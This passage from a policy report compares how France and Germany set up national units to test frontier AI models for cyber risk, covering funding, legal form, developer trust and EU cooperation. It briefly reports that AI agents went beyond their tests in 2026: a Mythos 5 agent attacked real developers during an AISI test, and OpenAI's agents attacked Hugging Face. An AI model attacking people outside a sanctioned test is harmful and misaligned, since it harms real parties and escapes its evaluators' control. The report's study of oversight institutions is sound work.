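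This gave INESIA experienced staff from the start. LNE has measured AI systems for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. Designing a fair, repeatable measurement takes much the same skill in any field, but LNE's experience with robots would not help it build a cyber range. LNE also belongs to the consortium that the AI Office hired to study AI-assisted cyber-attacks, so France and the EU may be able to share some of the tools it develops.

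ANSSI knows how attackers target French organisations and helps those organisations prepare. It held a crisis exercise for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Exercice de crise cyber du Sommet de l’IA* (2025) presents the lessons, along with a kit in English that lets other organisations run the exercise themselves. Such exercises test how people respond to an attack, not what a model can do, but model tests could make them more realistic. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, which can help organisers decide how quickly the events in an exercise should unfold.

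The LNE and Campus France descriptions of INESIA date from its launch. They cover how France organised the work, but not which models INESIA has tested since or which unreleased models developers have shared with it.

### Germany's institute and what it has done so far

In May 2024, Germany endorsed an international statement in Seoul that supported the creation of AI safety institutes, but it did not decide to create its own until 8 June 2026. Fox and Leicht (2025) complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that only Germany and Italy were missing from the international network of institutes. They presumably meant among the G7 countries, since the network had only ten members. Their think tank, Kira, wanted an independent scientific institute that would not act as a regulator.

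Until 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) did the government's work in this area. It carries out basic research on AI and develops security requirements and test methods. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government at first had no access to the model, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. In June, the National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to set up an institute. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said its experts should quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government, and he named AISI as an example to follow.

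AISI Deutschland started in Berlin as a new "virtual" institute that relies on two existing authorities. The BSI is responsible for security, meaning protection against attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, is responsible for safety, meaning protection against unintended faults. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives the example of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late.

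Having one authority handle unintended faults and another handle cyber-attacks works better for cars than for AI agents. During AISI's test in July, a Mythos 5 agent attacked real software developers, which was both an unintended fault and a cyber-attack. If something similar happened in a German test, both authorities would have a claim to lead the response, so they need to agree in advance which one will.

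By late October, almost five months after the decision to create an institute, the BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had still not tested Mythos itself, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarised the government's answers to questions in parliament. The BSI is the cyber authority at the centre of the institute, and Wildberger had given Mythos as an example. The BSI had looked into the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and it may have tested other frontier models. The government told parliament that it was still expanding its ability to assess advanced models independently, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026).

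mobiFlip's headline also mentions €250 million for safe AI. That money is for a framework contract for AI services that the government will use, so it does not show what AISI Deutschland can spend on testing.

On 13 November parliament debated a motion by the Greens to expand the BSI and turn AISI Deutschland into a powerful, independent testing body, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). Parliament sent the motion to its committees. The government also plans to expand the institute in a second phase. By late August, when Pralle and colleagues were writing, it had not decided on the institute's permanent legal form or where to put the expanded institute. Saarland and Bavaria had both campaigned to host it.

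### Proposals for the permanent German institute

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, proposed at least €100 million for a German institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The lowest of the other proposals is €60 million a year. Pralle and colleagues put the British AISI's annual funding at £66 million, so all of these proposals would fund a German unit on roughly the same scale. Bitkom wants the government to release the money only if the institute recruits top experts. This would keep the government from funding an expensive institute that lacks good testers, but such people may not want to join until the money is secure.

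Pay is a bigger obstacle. A German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the institute as a limited company owned entirely by the federal government, as Germany did with its innovation agency, SPRIND. A special law lets SPRIND itself decide to pay more when there are compelling reasons.

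The same law lets SPRIND manage 30% of its annual federal funding more flexibly, including by carrying it over into later years. With a budget of €75 million, that would be €22.5 million. A testing unit could save this money for months when several important models come out at once. Setting up the unit as a company would not in itself give it either freedom, so parliament would have to grant both by law.

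As the sole owner, the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. This control would keep a publicly funded company accountable, but a minister could also use it to stop an embarrassing report. The law should therefore guarantee the institute's right to publish, except for details that would help attackers.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, proposed a different arrangement in November, in which AISI Deutschland would secure access to the models and independent testing organisations would carry out the technical evaluations. TÜV companies would probably get some of this work, so the association has a commercial interest in the proposal. The idea has merit for industrial systems, where inspectors know the machines an attack might damage. But developers would have to trust several companies, rather than one institute, with unreleased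 models, and the institute would still need enough expertise to check its contractors' results.

### Where to put a national unit

| | Inside the cyber authority | Network of existing bodies | Separate institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The BSI's work before 2026 | INESIA; the first phase of AISI Deutschland | AISI in the UK; most plans for the permanent German institute |
| Threat intelligence | Strongest, because colleagues deal with real attacks | Good if the cyber authority shares what it knows | Needs agreements and staff with security clearance |
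| Freedom to publish | Limited by the authority's secrecy rules | Members may have to agree first | Potentially greatest, but needs legal protection |
| Hiring | Usually tied to ordinary public pay | Quick access to existing staff, who also have other work | Best if the law allows higher pay |
| Trust from developers | Weaker if the authority can also enforce rules | Depends on the member that developers trust least | Strongest if the institute has no enforcement powers |

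A separate institute can make up for its weaker access to threat intelligence by working closely with the cyber authority, as AISI does with the NCSC. A cyber authority has a harder time getting around its pay rules or persuading developers to overlook its legal powers. A separate institute's advantage in publishing is less clear, because political leaders can silence it too, as they reportedly did with CAISI.

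Germany's first phase raises particular problems of trust. The BSI (2026) told parliament that it supplies technical expertise to the BNetzA, which enforces the AI Act in Germany. Pralle and colleagues point out that the BNetzA might use information a developer had voluntarily shared with AISI Deutschland to ask the Commission to act. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities, not information about individual developers.

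That would reassure developers but make regulation somewhat harder. If AISI Deutschland found a flaw in a remote-access program, the BSI could warn users without knowing which model had helped to find it. But the BNetzA could not ask the Commission to examine the model without knowing which one it was. The rule would also be hard to follow in the first phase, because the institute's work takes place within these same two authorities.

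The BSI has stressed that AISI Deutschland will not act as a regulator. But in October the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said that the major AI companies lacked commitment and seriousness about security, and called for binding rules and a body to enforce them, according to dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*. She had good grounds for this criticism after that summer's incidents, but it might make a company hesitate before giving her staff access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

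The right legal form cannot guarantee access either, as AISI found when the White House intervened in September 2026.

For a large country, a separate institute with close ties to the cyber authority is the best long-term arrangement. A network makes sense as a first step because it can start quickly. Germany's was operating about two months after the decision to create it. But the temporary arrangement could last for years, with staff fitting model tests around their main jobs. A small country could put a few specialists in its cyber authority and rely on other countries for the most difficult tests.

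### What a government gains from its own unit

Governments learn little about AI-assisted attacks from past incidents. German officials assume that attackers already use generative AI but have not been able to prove its direct use in any incident at a federal body, according to the Bundestag's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026). In a survey of more than 500 companies by the BSI and the TÜV-Verband, 17% reported an attack or attempted fraud in the previous 12 months that involved AI or might have, but only 6% had a confirmed case (TÜV-Verband, *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet*). Model tests can show what attackers are able to do before investigators find evidence of it in real attacks.

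Such tests could make advice to operators of essential services more specific. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warned in *IA & cybersécurité* that publishing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and that many organisations already can't keep their systems up to date. A national unit could measure how long a model takes to turn a patch into a working attack on software that the country's hospitals use. If the model took six hours, the cyber authority would have a strong reason to tell hospitals to isolate the affected system at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled update.

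The unit would also brief ministers. The German proposals include regular risk assessments for all government departments, and Pralle and colleagues expect the institute to provide quick analyses when risks change suddenly. After a result like the one on Zero Energy, the government's own experts could explain the test's limitations to a minister and find out whether important national networks had the same weaknesses as the simulated one. Without such experts, Germany depends on what foreign institutes choose to share.

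### Whether 27 units would waste scarce expertise

If every EU country gave its unit the €75 million a year that Bitkom wants for Germany, the total would be about €2 billion. If each of the 27 units had as many staff as AISI, roughly 100, they would need about 2,700 people, compared with about 40 in the AI Office's safety unit. Europe would struggle to find that many specialists, and it needs the same people to defend hospitals and power companies. ENISA already warns that national authorities might not be able to handle several large incidents at once.

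Developers would also face 27 requests for access to each unreleased model, and every additional copy or account would create another opportunity for theft. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* warns that evaluations can spill over into the real world, as AISI's did in July, so each unit would need a secure testing site.

But some duplication is useful. For example, a second team might have caught the router mistake in Zero Energy. The work also differs in purpose, since the AI Office checks whether a developer has obeyed the law, while a national unit assesses how a model could affect its own country's networks. Part of that assessment may be classified.

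The sensible compromise is for member states to share the expensive parts of testing. ENISA has suggested common EU benchmarks for advanced models, with standard tests on cyber ranges and simulations of attacks that combine several flaws. It recommends that national authorities check critical infrastructure for weaknesses and learn to evaluate products with AI functions. The European Commission wants the EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027 to draw on expertise in the member states. France and Germany could contribute specialists and cyber ranges, and smaller countries could use the results to advise their own operators.

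The criticism that national units duplicate work is therefore convincing if all 27 EU countries build their own copy of AISI, but not if two or three build large units and every other country has a small team of experts. Sharing will still take effort, because national units may classify their best tests and developers may forbid them to pass on results. AISI Deutschland was already in contact with its French counterpart in August 2026, before its official launch, so the two could agree to share hacking tasks and cyber ranges before each builds its own.
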